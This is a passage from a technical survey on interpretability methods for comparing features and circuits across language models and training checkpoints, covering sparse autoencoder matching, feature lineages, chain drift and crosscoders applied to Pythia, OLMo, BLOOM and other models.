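More seriously, the comparisons leave out how a head matches query directions with key directions. Two heads can read from the same query and key subspaces but match the directions differently, and so attend to different tokens. They would still score 64 on both comparisons.

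Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether heads with the same role in the IOI circuit have similar subspaces. They ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by similarity, and a pair that shared a role outranked a pair that didn't about 81% of the time. But pairs that share a role are so rare (only 15 are pairs of induction heads, for example) that most of the top-ranked pairs were false matches. Average precision was 0.047, where a perfect ranking would score 1. No other weight-based measure of the five they tried did better, but this precision is too low to assign roles to individual heads. In many recent models, several heads also share one key and value matrix, so those heads always match perfectly on keys and values.

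Weight subspaces, like signals, can only be compared in a shared basis. Suppose the residual stream of a copy of GPT-2 small is randomly rotated in a way that preserves the model's function. Each head still does exactly what its original does, but its projection kernel with the original drops to about 5.3. A low score between models trained from different seeds is therefore not evidence that their heads differ.

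The measure is more useful between nearby checkpoints, although Yamagiwa and colleagues applied it only within single models. One could check for drift by comparing the token embeddings at the two checkpoints, since a rotation of the whole residual stream would rotate them too. For two models of the same width trained from different seeds, one could estimate a single rotation from activations on shared text and apply it to all the heads before comparing them. The chance level would then have to be re-estimated from unrelated heads put through the same alignment, because a rotation chosen to make two models agree may also raise the overlap between unrelated heads.

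## Matching learned features after training

To compare models in finer detail than whole heads allow, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model or checkpoint and look for matching features. This works even if the models have different numbers of heads, or none. But because each SAE is trained separately, a feature without a match may be missing from the other model, or the other SAE may not have learned it.

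### Pairing by activation or by direction

For an activation vector $h$, an SAE's feature activations $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$ are

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. In a top-$k$ SAE, it keeps only the $k$ largest. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when feature $i$ fires, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the feature's decoder direction, determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

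One can therefore compare two features by when they fire or by what they write. For the first comparison, one runs both models on the same text and correlates the features' activations over all tokens $s$:

$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(a'_v(s)-\bar a'_v)}{\lVert a_u-\bar a_u\rVert\,\lVert a'_v-\bar a'_v\rVert}.$$

For the second, one computes the cosine similarity between the two features' decoder directions. Either way, one gets a table of similarities and pairs the features by best match or one-to-one assignment, as with heads.

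Comparing directions makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates for the residual stream, and models trained from different seeds do not. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested this on nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations poorly. From the second block on, its explained variance was negative, meaning that always predicting the average activation would have worked better. McCann then rotated each model's activations to fit the first model's as closely as possible. The rotations looked like random ones, and applying them raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

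This is good evidence that the coordinates are unrelated, but weaker evidence that the models share features. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations also scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so an SAE can reconstruct data well even when the data doesn't contain its features.

Even within one run, the coordinates can drift. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 in one layer of one model. The final checkpoint's own SAE had an explained variance of 0.91. Applying one checkpoint's SAE to the other gave −0.86, and a fitted rotation raised this to 0.73. For a rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions,

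$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d\,(1-c),$$

where $c$ is the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated version. The reported distance of 16.8 in 512 dimensions gives $c\approx0.72$. An otherwise unchanged feature would thus typically have a decoder cosine of about 0.72 with its earlier self, barely above the usual cutoff of 0.7.

Correlation avoids this problem because it doesn't compare directions. It also works for models of different widths if they split text into the same tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses correlation to pair features of Pythia-70m with features of Pythia-160m, among other models. It matches each feature with the one it correlates with most, then compares how the paired features are arranged in the two models.

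Before that comparison, they removed pairs of features that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and many-to-one matches. Removing the punctuation and padding pairs raised the similarity considerably. Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to compare well-matched features, but the result then applies only to those features. The share of features that remained after filtering should appear next to the score.

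### Two dictionaries for one model

Judging a match between two models requires knowing how well two SAEs agree on a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the seed for the SAE's starting weights. They matched features between SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

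Two SAEs trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two trained on Pythia-160m shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning, so interpretable features are not necessarily reproducible.

Smaller dictionaries match better across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared seeds at three dictionary sizes, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compared them for a dictionary of only 15 features.

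| Source | Features per SAE | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | 15 | 93% |
| *Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160m | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

The models and matching rules differ between rows, so the table shows a trend rather than a precise relationship. The largest dictionary in *Atomic Features* also had twice as many active features per token as the smaller two, and Paulo and Belrose report that having more active features lowers agreement. Using a small dictionary does not help with matching circuits if it lacks the features that a task needs.

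Features also vary widely in how often they reappear, which an average doesn't show. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% had a match in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time. This is much higher than 42%, partly because a match required only a decoder cosine of 0.7. Best match and one-to-one assignment gave nearly the same set of matched features, so the choice between them matters much less here than it can for heads.

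Removing stable features also damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared random groups of stable features with groups of unstable features four times as large, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity.

The unstable features of different SAEs spanned much the same subspace, so they were not just noise. If a model represents something in a plane, for example, two SAEs can each cover that plane with a different pair of directions, so that neither direction in one pair matches a direction in the other. SAEs did this in a simulation with known features. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a language model has the same origin.

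### Raising the agreement between SAEs

More training data improves matching, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of features strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 28.9% did after 50 million.

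Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that a dictionary is reproducible. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case with limited training data, in which reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

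Changing the type of SAE can help more. In GPT-2, an SAE that penalises total activation instead of keeping the top $k$ features had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but its explained variance was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.89 for the top-$k$ SAE.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m. The share of live features that strictly matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features died. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of matched features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the improvement comes from the smaller effective dictionary.

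Agreement can also be artificially high if two SAEs start from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same weights, and they think this probably helped an earlier study match features between layers.

The same problem may affect some of the results above. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched pairs, and in two of them the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. In one of these two pairs, the features have almost unrelated directions and different meanings.

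Shared starting weights could also explain why decoder directions match so closely in McCann's results, with average best cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between seeds. If the models' coordinates are related by a random rotation, the directions should hardly match. The best of 32,768 random directions in 512 dimensions has an average cosine of only about 0.18 with a given direction. Using a different SAE seed for each model would show whether the matches result from the shared starting weights.

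### Comparing Pythia with Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024, a different team from the two Wang teams in earlier sections) measured both the variation between random seeds and the difference between two architectures. They compared Pythia-160m with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models, ran the models on a million tokens, and used correlation to find each Pythia feature's best match in Mamba. They then repeated the matching for two closer comparisons.

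| Pythia-160m's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160m trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160m, with other SAE seeds | 0.81 |

The 0.74 is only 0.07 below the score for two sets of SAEs on the same model, 0.81. Changing the model's seed accounts for 0.05 of that gap, and changing the architecture accounts for the other 0.02. The 0.02 may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because a larger pool of candidates tends to raise the best match. Mamba has 24 layers, so each Pythia feature has 589,824 candidates there, twice as many as in another Pythia model.

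Wang, Ge and colleagues found that features with a correlation near 1 are typically simple ones that fire on individual tokens, such as punctuation marks or word endings. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below about 0.2 usually had no clear meaning. A feature that fires on every comma is likely to have a close match in any model that processes the same text, even if the models use commas differently.

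The average is therefore weak evidence about features that carry a circuit's intermediate results, such as which name has occurred twice in an IOI prompt. To reduce the influence of complexity, Wang, Ge and colleagues subtracted each feature's score between Pythia seeds from its score with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features. Reporting these differences for a circuit's own features would better support a claim about that circuit. Repeating the match with a randomly initialised model would also show how much of the correlation comes from the text alone.

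### Following features through training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied feature matching to checkpoints. They trained a separate SAE on each of four layers in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m at seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They then followed the features in four steps:

1. Record all activations on the same 20,000 tokens, and keep the features that fire on at least 0.5% of them.
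2. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation.
3. Accept a pair if its correlation is at least 0.5. Features without an accepted partner count as newly born or dead.
4. Join the accepted pairs into lineages.

Stecher and colleagues call a lineage a persistent carrier if it is stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160m had 51 carriers and Pythia-410m had 49, compared with 2,408 and 4,114 active features at the end of training. Of these carriers, 73% in Pythia-160m and 59% in Pythia-410m already existed at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. About a third were weakly active even at step 0, before training began. They conclude that training settles on a scaffold of features very early and then builds around it.

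The definition accounts for some of this, because a lineage has to exist by step 40,000 to be present at four of the six checkpoints. Carriers that are stable at all six must have existed by step 1,000, since that is one of the six, yet the paper cites this as evidence that a stricter threshold strengthens the result. In Pythia-160m, as the threshold gets stricter, the number of early carriers stays at 37 while the total falls from 51 to 43 to 37.

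To test whether carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once, in all four layers, and measured the rise in prediction loss. For comparison, they removed two similarly sized groups of other features. They had arranged the features in a hierarchy, where a feature ranks higher if it fires on the tokens of many others. One group had the same rank as the carriers but shorter lineages, and the other came from the bottom of the hierarchy. The table gives the rise in loss in nats (the natural-logarithm unit), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

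| Features removed | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same rank, shorter lineage | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410m, carriers clearly matter more than either comparison group. In Pythia-160m, the intervals for carriers and shorter lineages overlap considerably. Removing the 19 carriers there without a clear meaning, many of which fire on encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001. A feature can therefore persist through most of training and have a clear meaning, yet contribute little that the model can't replace.

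Noise between SAEs is a bigger concern. Each Pythia-160m SAE has 49,152 features but was trained on only 256,000 activations according to the main text, or 128,000 according to an appendix. With 32 active features per activation, the average feature fired at most about 170 times. Ghosh and colleagues' smallest sample was about 20 times larger and still gave only 2.2% strict matches for one type of SAE. The matching rule here is looser, and the 0.5% cutoff keeps only features that fire often, which probably helps. Even so, many of the apparent births and deaths could come from retraining the SAE.

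This could also affect the finding that broad features last longer. In Pythia-160m, 43% of the features with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. But Paulo and Belrose found that features that fire often are also more likely to reappear when only the SAE's seed changes. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with new seeds, and the number of carriers varied by at most 12%, but this does not show that the same features came back. A direct test would be to train two SAEs with different seeds at each checkpoint and count how many features match between them.

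Sometimes the SAE fails in a way that more data can't fix. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. Training the final checkpoint's SAE on ten times as much data raised the number of active features only from 37 to 38. The layer's activations had collapsed into about 13 effective dimensions, and the SAE could no longer represent them properly. By feature matching, almost all of the layer's features had disappeared, but Tigges and colleagues saw head (11,0) in the same layer become a stronger successor head late in training.

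### Firing patterns settle before directions

A study that matches features by correlation would conclude that the carriers became stable much earlier than a study that uses decoder cosine would. At step 1,000, within the first 1% of training, their firing patterns already correlated highly with the final ones, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to the final ones and moved towards them over the rest of training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same order in other work, where directions keep drifting after a feature's meaning has settled.

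Stecher and colleagues also put the carriers' decoder directions from step 1,000 into the final SAEs. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160m and 0.61 in Pythia-410m, slightly more than removing the carriers did. Using the old encoder rows instead raised it by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. They interpret this to mean that early training determines what a feature responds to, and later training adjusts its output.

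The selection of carriers probably exaggerates the gap, because building lineages from correlations favours features whose firing patterns change slowly. Matching by decoder cosine would have favoured features with stable directions. Building lineages both ways would test whether firing patterns still settle first.

The residual stream may also have rotated. Every decoder direction would then change even if no feature changed its effect on the model, and an old direction would do damage because the later layers no longer read it correctly. One could check this by fitting a single rotation between two checkpoints' residual streams on the same text, applying it to all the decoder directions, and recalculating the cosines. A sharp rise would mean that most of the drift was a change of coordinates, whereas if the cosines stayed low, the features would have changed what they write.

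### Why a chain of matches can mislead

A lineage links features at distant checkpoints only through the checkpoints in between. Because small changes add up, each link can pass the test while the first and last features have little in common.

A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors after subtracting their means. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. As *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains, the angle between the first and third vectors can be as large as the sum of the two angles between neighbours. Two links at 0.5 therefore allow 120 degrees of drift, which is a correlation of −0.5. If the two links have correlations $a$ and $b$, the exact limits, proved in *when is correlation transitive*, are

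$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; r\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

For $a=b=0.5$, this gives a range from −0.5 to 1. Three such links allow any angle up to 180 degrees, so they impose no restriction. A lineage from step 1,000 to step 143,000 has five links.

SAE features rarely fire and their activations are never negative, so in practice their correlations don't fall far below zero. But the first and last features in a chain of matches can still be completely different. Suppose a feature fires on 100 occurrences of "Monday" in a sample of 20,000 tokens. At the next checkpoint, its match fires on those tokens and on 100 occurrences of "Friday". At the third checkpoint, the matched feature fires only on those "Friday" tokens. If all activations are equally strong, both links have a correlation of about 0.71, well above the cutoff, even though the first and last features never fire on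 the same token.

In the worst case, every link in a five-link chain would need a correlation of at least 0.978 for the two ends to have a correlation of 0.5. If the changes at different links are unrelated, the correlations multiply, so five links at 0.9 give 0.59 and five at 0.5 give 0.03.

Chain drift can be addressed by directly correlating the features at the two ends of a chain, which requires no further training. Stecher and colleagues did this for the carriers and found high correlations, so chain drift is not a serious objection to their results on those features. It is a greater concern for the survival rates, which count any unbroken lineage.

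A chain can also break when the model hasn't changed, because one SAE in the middle missed the feature. If each link had an independent 42% chance of success, as the result for Pythia-160m might suggest, only 1.3% of features would still be matched after five links. The true figure would be higher, since some features are much more reproducible than others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, the stable half of the features would be enough to keep at least 40% of all chains unbroken. Even then, more than half of the chains could break without any change in the model.

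### How many edges remain comparable

Missing matches limit comparisons of circuits more than comparisons of feature lists. An edge in a feature circuit connects two features, so we can look for that edge in the other circuit only if both features have matches there. If a share $m$ of features have matches, and the matches are independent, we can compare a share $m^2$ of edges. A path of three edges contains four features, so we can compare only a share $m^4$ of such paths.

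| Features matched | Edges comparable | Three-edge paths comparable |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 42% | 18% | 3% |
| 75% | 56% | 32% |

With the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B, a comparison would cover only about 9% of the edges. Suppose one describes an unchanged circuit twice, using a different set of SAEs each time, and the two sets agree this poorly. If edges without a counterpart count as different, the Jaccard index is 0.09/1.91, or about 0.05, and the circuit appears to have changed almost completely. Leaving those edges out can raise the index to 1, but it then covers only a small part of the circuit. The share of comparable edges should therefore appear next to the overlap score.

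The independence assumption may be too pessimistic. A circuit search selects features with large effects, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducible features account for most of the effect. Matched features may also tend to connect to each other, in which case up to 30% of edges could be comparable when 30% of features match. But complex features match less well than simple ones, and a circuit's most informative features may be complex. To settle this for a given circuit, one can count the matches among its own features and weight each edge by its importance.

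Some of the lost edges may also connect the same subspaces in both circuits, even though the features describing those subspaces differ. Treating groups of related features as nodes could recover these edges, though broad groups would also raise the overlap expected by chance. Researchers can avoid pairing features afterwards by training the dictionaries jointly or by starting each one from the previous checkpoint's features.

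## Training one set of features for several models

Crosscoders, introduced in 2024, are sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on several models or checkpoints at once. The models or checkpoints all share one list of features, so researchers don't need to match features from separately trained SAEs. But the training method itself can create a correspondence between the models, or hide one.

### One set of activations, several decoders

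Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow grammatical features through pretraining. If $x_c$ is the activation vector of checkpoint $c$ at some token, the crosscoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c}W_{\text{enc}}^{c}x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\,c}+b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but the feature activations $f$ are common to all of them. Feature $i$ therefore has one activation per token and a separate decoder vector $d_i^{\,c}$ for each checkpoint. The training loss is

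$$\mathcal L=\sum_c\lVert x_c-\hat x_c\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^{\,c}\rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with a feature's activation and with the length (norm) of its decoder vector at every checkpoint. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct one checkpoint, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking its decoder vector there to almost zero. A feature counts as shared if its decoder vectors have similar norms in both models, and as exclusive to one model if its decoder norm in the other is close to zero.

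A shared feature's decoder vectors can differ between models in direction and in number of dimensions, so a crosscoder can handle rotated coordinates and models of different widths. But the feature's activations are shared, so it must fire on the same tokens in every model. If a feature fires only on "Monday" at one checkpoint and on all weekdays at the next, the crosscoder has to represent it as two features or as a compromise between them. In Pythia, Stecher and colleagues found that firing patterns settle early while decoder directions keep changing. A crosscoder would show the changes in direction directly, but not the changes in firing.

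### Present in both checkpoints, important in one

The relative decoder norm measures how much a feature belongs to the later checkpoint $B$ rather than the earlier checkpoint $A$:

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{B}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{B}\rVert}.$$

It is 0 if the feature exists only at $A$, 1 if it exists only at $B$, and 0.5 if the norms are equal.

A large decoder norm means that a feature accounts for part of the activations, but the model may not use it for the task in question. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also estimate each feature's indirect effect, $e_i$. This is how much setting the feature to zero would shift the model's preference from the right answer to the wrong one, measured as a difference in log probability. They estimate it with integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG uses for edges. The relative indirect effect is the same ratio with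 effects in place of norms:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i=\frac{|e_i^{B}|}{|e_i^{A}|+|e_i^{B}|}.$$

With three checkpoints, they report each checkpoint's share of the total.

In an invented example, a feature marks plural subjects and has decoder norms of 1.0 at $A$ and 1.1 at $B$. Its relative decoder norm is 0.52, so it counts as shared. Removing it shifts the choice of verb by 0.02 at $A$, where later layers don't yet use it, and by 0.58 at $B$. The relative indirect effect is 0.58/0.60, or 0.97. Both checkpoints represent plural subjects, but almost all of the feature's effect on verb agreement is at $B$.

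The ratio can hide differences between checkpoints because it ignores signs, like Tigges and colleagues' ratios for the IOI circuit. A feature that hurts performance by 0.4 at $A$ and helps by 0.4 at $B$ scores 0.5. Bayazit and colleagues also set effects below 0.1 to zero. If they apply this cutoff to each checkpoint separately, a feature with effects of 0.11 and 0.09 scores 0, as if it mattered only at the first checkpoint. The effects should appear next to the ratio.

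To validate the measure, they removed the ten most important features for each agreement task one at a time and compared the actual effects at two checkpoints. The ratio of these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative indirect effect in both Pythia and OLMo. Its correlation with the relative decoder norm was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. This is good evidence that the gradient estimates are accurate. But an estimate of the effect of removing a feature should predict that effect better than a norm does, so the comparison doesn't show which measure is better for deciding whether a feature is present.

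### Agreement features in three models

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They picked checkpoints at which accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the similarity of the activations changed markedly. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Because they chose these checkpoints for their differences, the number of features that appear or vanish between them is a poor estimate of the usual rate of change.

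They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose at each checkpoint of a triplet when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

| Model | Checkpoints (billions of tokens) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1, 4, 286 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo | 4, 33, 3,048 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM | 6, 55, 341 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

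The paper describes the increase in loss as mostly below 0.2, but it is higher at the last checkpoint in all three models. If the loss is in nats, an increase of 0.54 multiplies perplexity by 1.7. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what the final Pythia model uses, and a feature that seems to vanish by then may still be in the model. The low figures at early checkpoints are less reassuring, because those models already predict poorly and have less performance to lose.

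In Pythia, the features that mattered most for agreement became more abstract as training went on. A detector of the word fragment "-ans" had 53% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. A detector of plural nouns for people, such as "students", had 68% of its effect at 4 billion tokens and 30% at 286 billion. A detector of nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had 82% of its effect at the last checkpoint. The model's features kept changing between the last two checkpoints, although its accuracy hardly changed.

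In BLOOM, some early features, such as a detector of English main verbs, worked in only one language. To measure sharing between languages, Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. The overlap was clearly higher at the last checkpoint than at the middle one, especially among languages in Latin script. Accuracy was similar at the two checkpoints, though slightly lower at the middle one for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones detected punctuation or brackets. A feature shared between languages can therefore be weak evidence that they share a grammatical mechanism.

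### Shared features that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, a feature contributes less to one model than to the other, and the penalty reduces its weaker decoder vector to zero. Suppose a single feature always fires with strength 1 and should contribute a vector of length $a$. Training minimises $(a-n)^2+\lambda n$ over the decoder norm $n$, which gives $n=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $\lambda=0.4$ and $a$ is 1.0 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, the norms are 0.8 and 0. The feature then looks absent from the second model, although it is present at a fifth of its strength in the first. The missing information ends up in the reconstruction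 error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the information in both models, but with different features. Suppose that a concept needs a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. One shared feature with activation 1 adds $1+1=2$ to the penalty. Two exclusive features that fire on the same tokens also add 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. When the two models are checkpoints, latent decoupling makes one lasting feature look like an old one that vanished and a new one that emerged.

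Minder and colleagues test for both errors with latent scaling. They take a feature that seems exclusive to the chat version of a model and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ is the base model's activation vector. They calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide $\beta^{\text{base}}$ by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To distinguish the two errors, they repeat the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction error, which reveals shrinkage, and on the reconstruction itself, which reveals decoupling.

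The tested remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of that feature's decoder norms and keeps the $nk$ largest products. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak decoder vector towards zero. In the decoupling example, the shared feature uses one of the $nk$ places and the exclusive pair uses two, so training favours the shared feature.

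The two kinds of crosscoder gave different results on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original penalty, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent-scaling test. With BatchTopK, most of the apparently exclusive features passed.

A causal test supported this result. Minder and colleagues added features from the chat model to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions. For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 features by relative norm. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on nine tokens near the start of the response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. All the features together closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder, so the two captured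 about the same information, but relative norm identified the features with the larger effect only with BatchTopK.

This study's norm measure divides the difference between a feature's two decoder norms by the larger norm, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature counts as exclusive to the chat model if it scores above 0.9, which means its norm in the base model is less than a fifth of its norm in the chat model. The equivalent cutoff for the relative decoder norm is about 0.83, so the two studies' cutoffs aren't interchangeable.

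These errors may affect the results from pretraining, because Bayazit and colleagues used the original penalty. In Pythia, a feature that detected "man" had 52% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The model probably didn't forget the word and relearn it. It may have temporarily relied on other features for agreement, or the crosscoder may have reconstructed the same information through other features at the middle checkpoint. The relative indirect effect can't distinguish these explanations, because if the penalty has shrunk the feature's decoder vector to zero, removing the feature has no effect, even if the model uses the information.

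Latent scaling isn't a reliable check here either. It tests for the chat model's direction in the base model, which makes sense because fine-tuning usually changes directions little. But distant pretraining checkpoints can represent the same feature in different directions. A better test is whether a linear classifier can predict when the feature fires from one checkpoint's activations alone.

### Differences that shared activations can hide

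Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models. BatchTopK limits the number of feature activations in each batch, and shared and exclusive features count equally toward that limit. Because a shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models and an exclusive feature improves only one, the crosscoder tends to learn shared features first.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by reserving features for each model. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder has features for model $A$ only, features for model $B$ only, and shared features. It reconstructs each model from its own features and the shared ones. Features reserved for $A$ therefore always have a decoder norm of zero in $B$, and $B$'s reconstruction error never influences them during training.

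They applied it to two pairs of models from different families. The first pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The second was GPT-OSS-20B, whose activations have 2,880 dimensions, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose activations have 4,096.

These models split text into different tokens, so the method first aligns their activations. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method extends the shorter piece until both cover the same text. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for over 99% of 1,000 test texts. Pythia models of different sizes share a tokenizer, so they wouldn't need this step, but one would still have to choose which layers to compare.

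To test the shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama more sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and averaged their decoder vectors in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a similar way. The Llama direction came from a separate method and had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's features for Llama. This is decent evidence that the shared features match directions in Llama to corresponding ones in Qwen, at least for sycophancy.

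The dedicated features included one in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs, which differed in seed and number of dedicated features. Several narrower political features appeared in only two or three runs. Most dedicated features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

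In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new design found more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The tradeoff is less attractive for comparing circuits, because each false positive makes the models look more different than they are.

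The number of exclusive features is also chosen in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model, and the crosscoder would have the same reserved groups even if the models were identical. One could measure the effect of this choice by training the crosscoder on two copies of one model and checking which features fill the reserved groups. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably too similar for the method, since Jiralerspong and Bricken already had trouble in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

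A feature can be exclusive to one model even if the other model also has the concept. Llama can encode information about the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

### Crosscoders for 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, for both Pythia-160m and Pythia-6.9b. They tracked each feature's decoder norm over training. Some features existed from the start and gradually faded, while most others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

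Most of the features that formed during training had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed then had to last almost to the end of training to exceed 60%.

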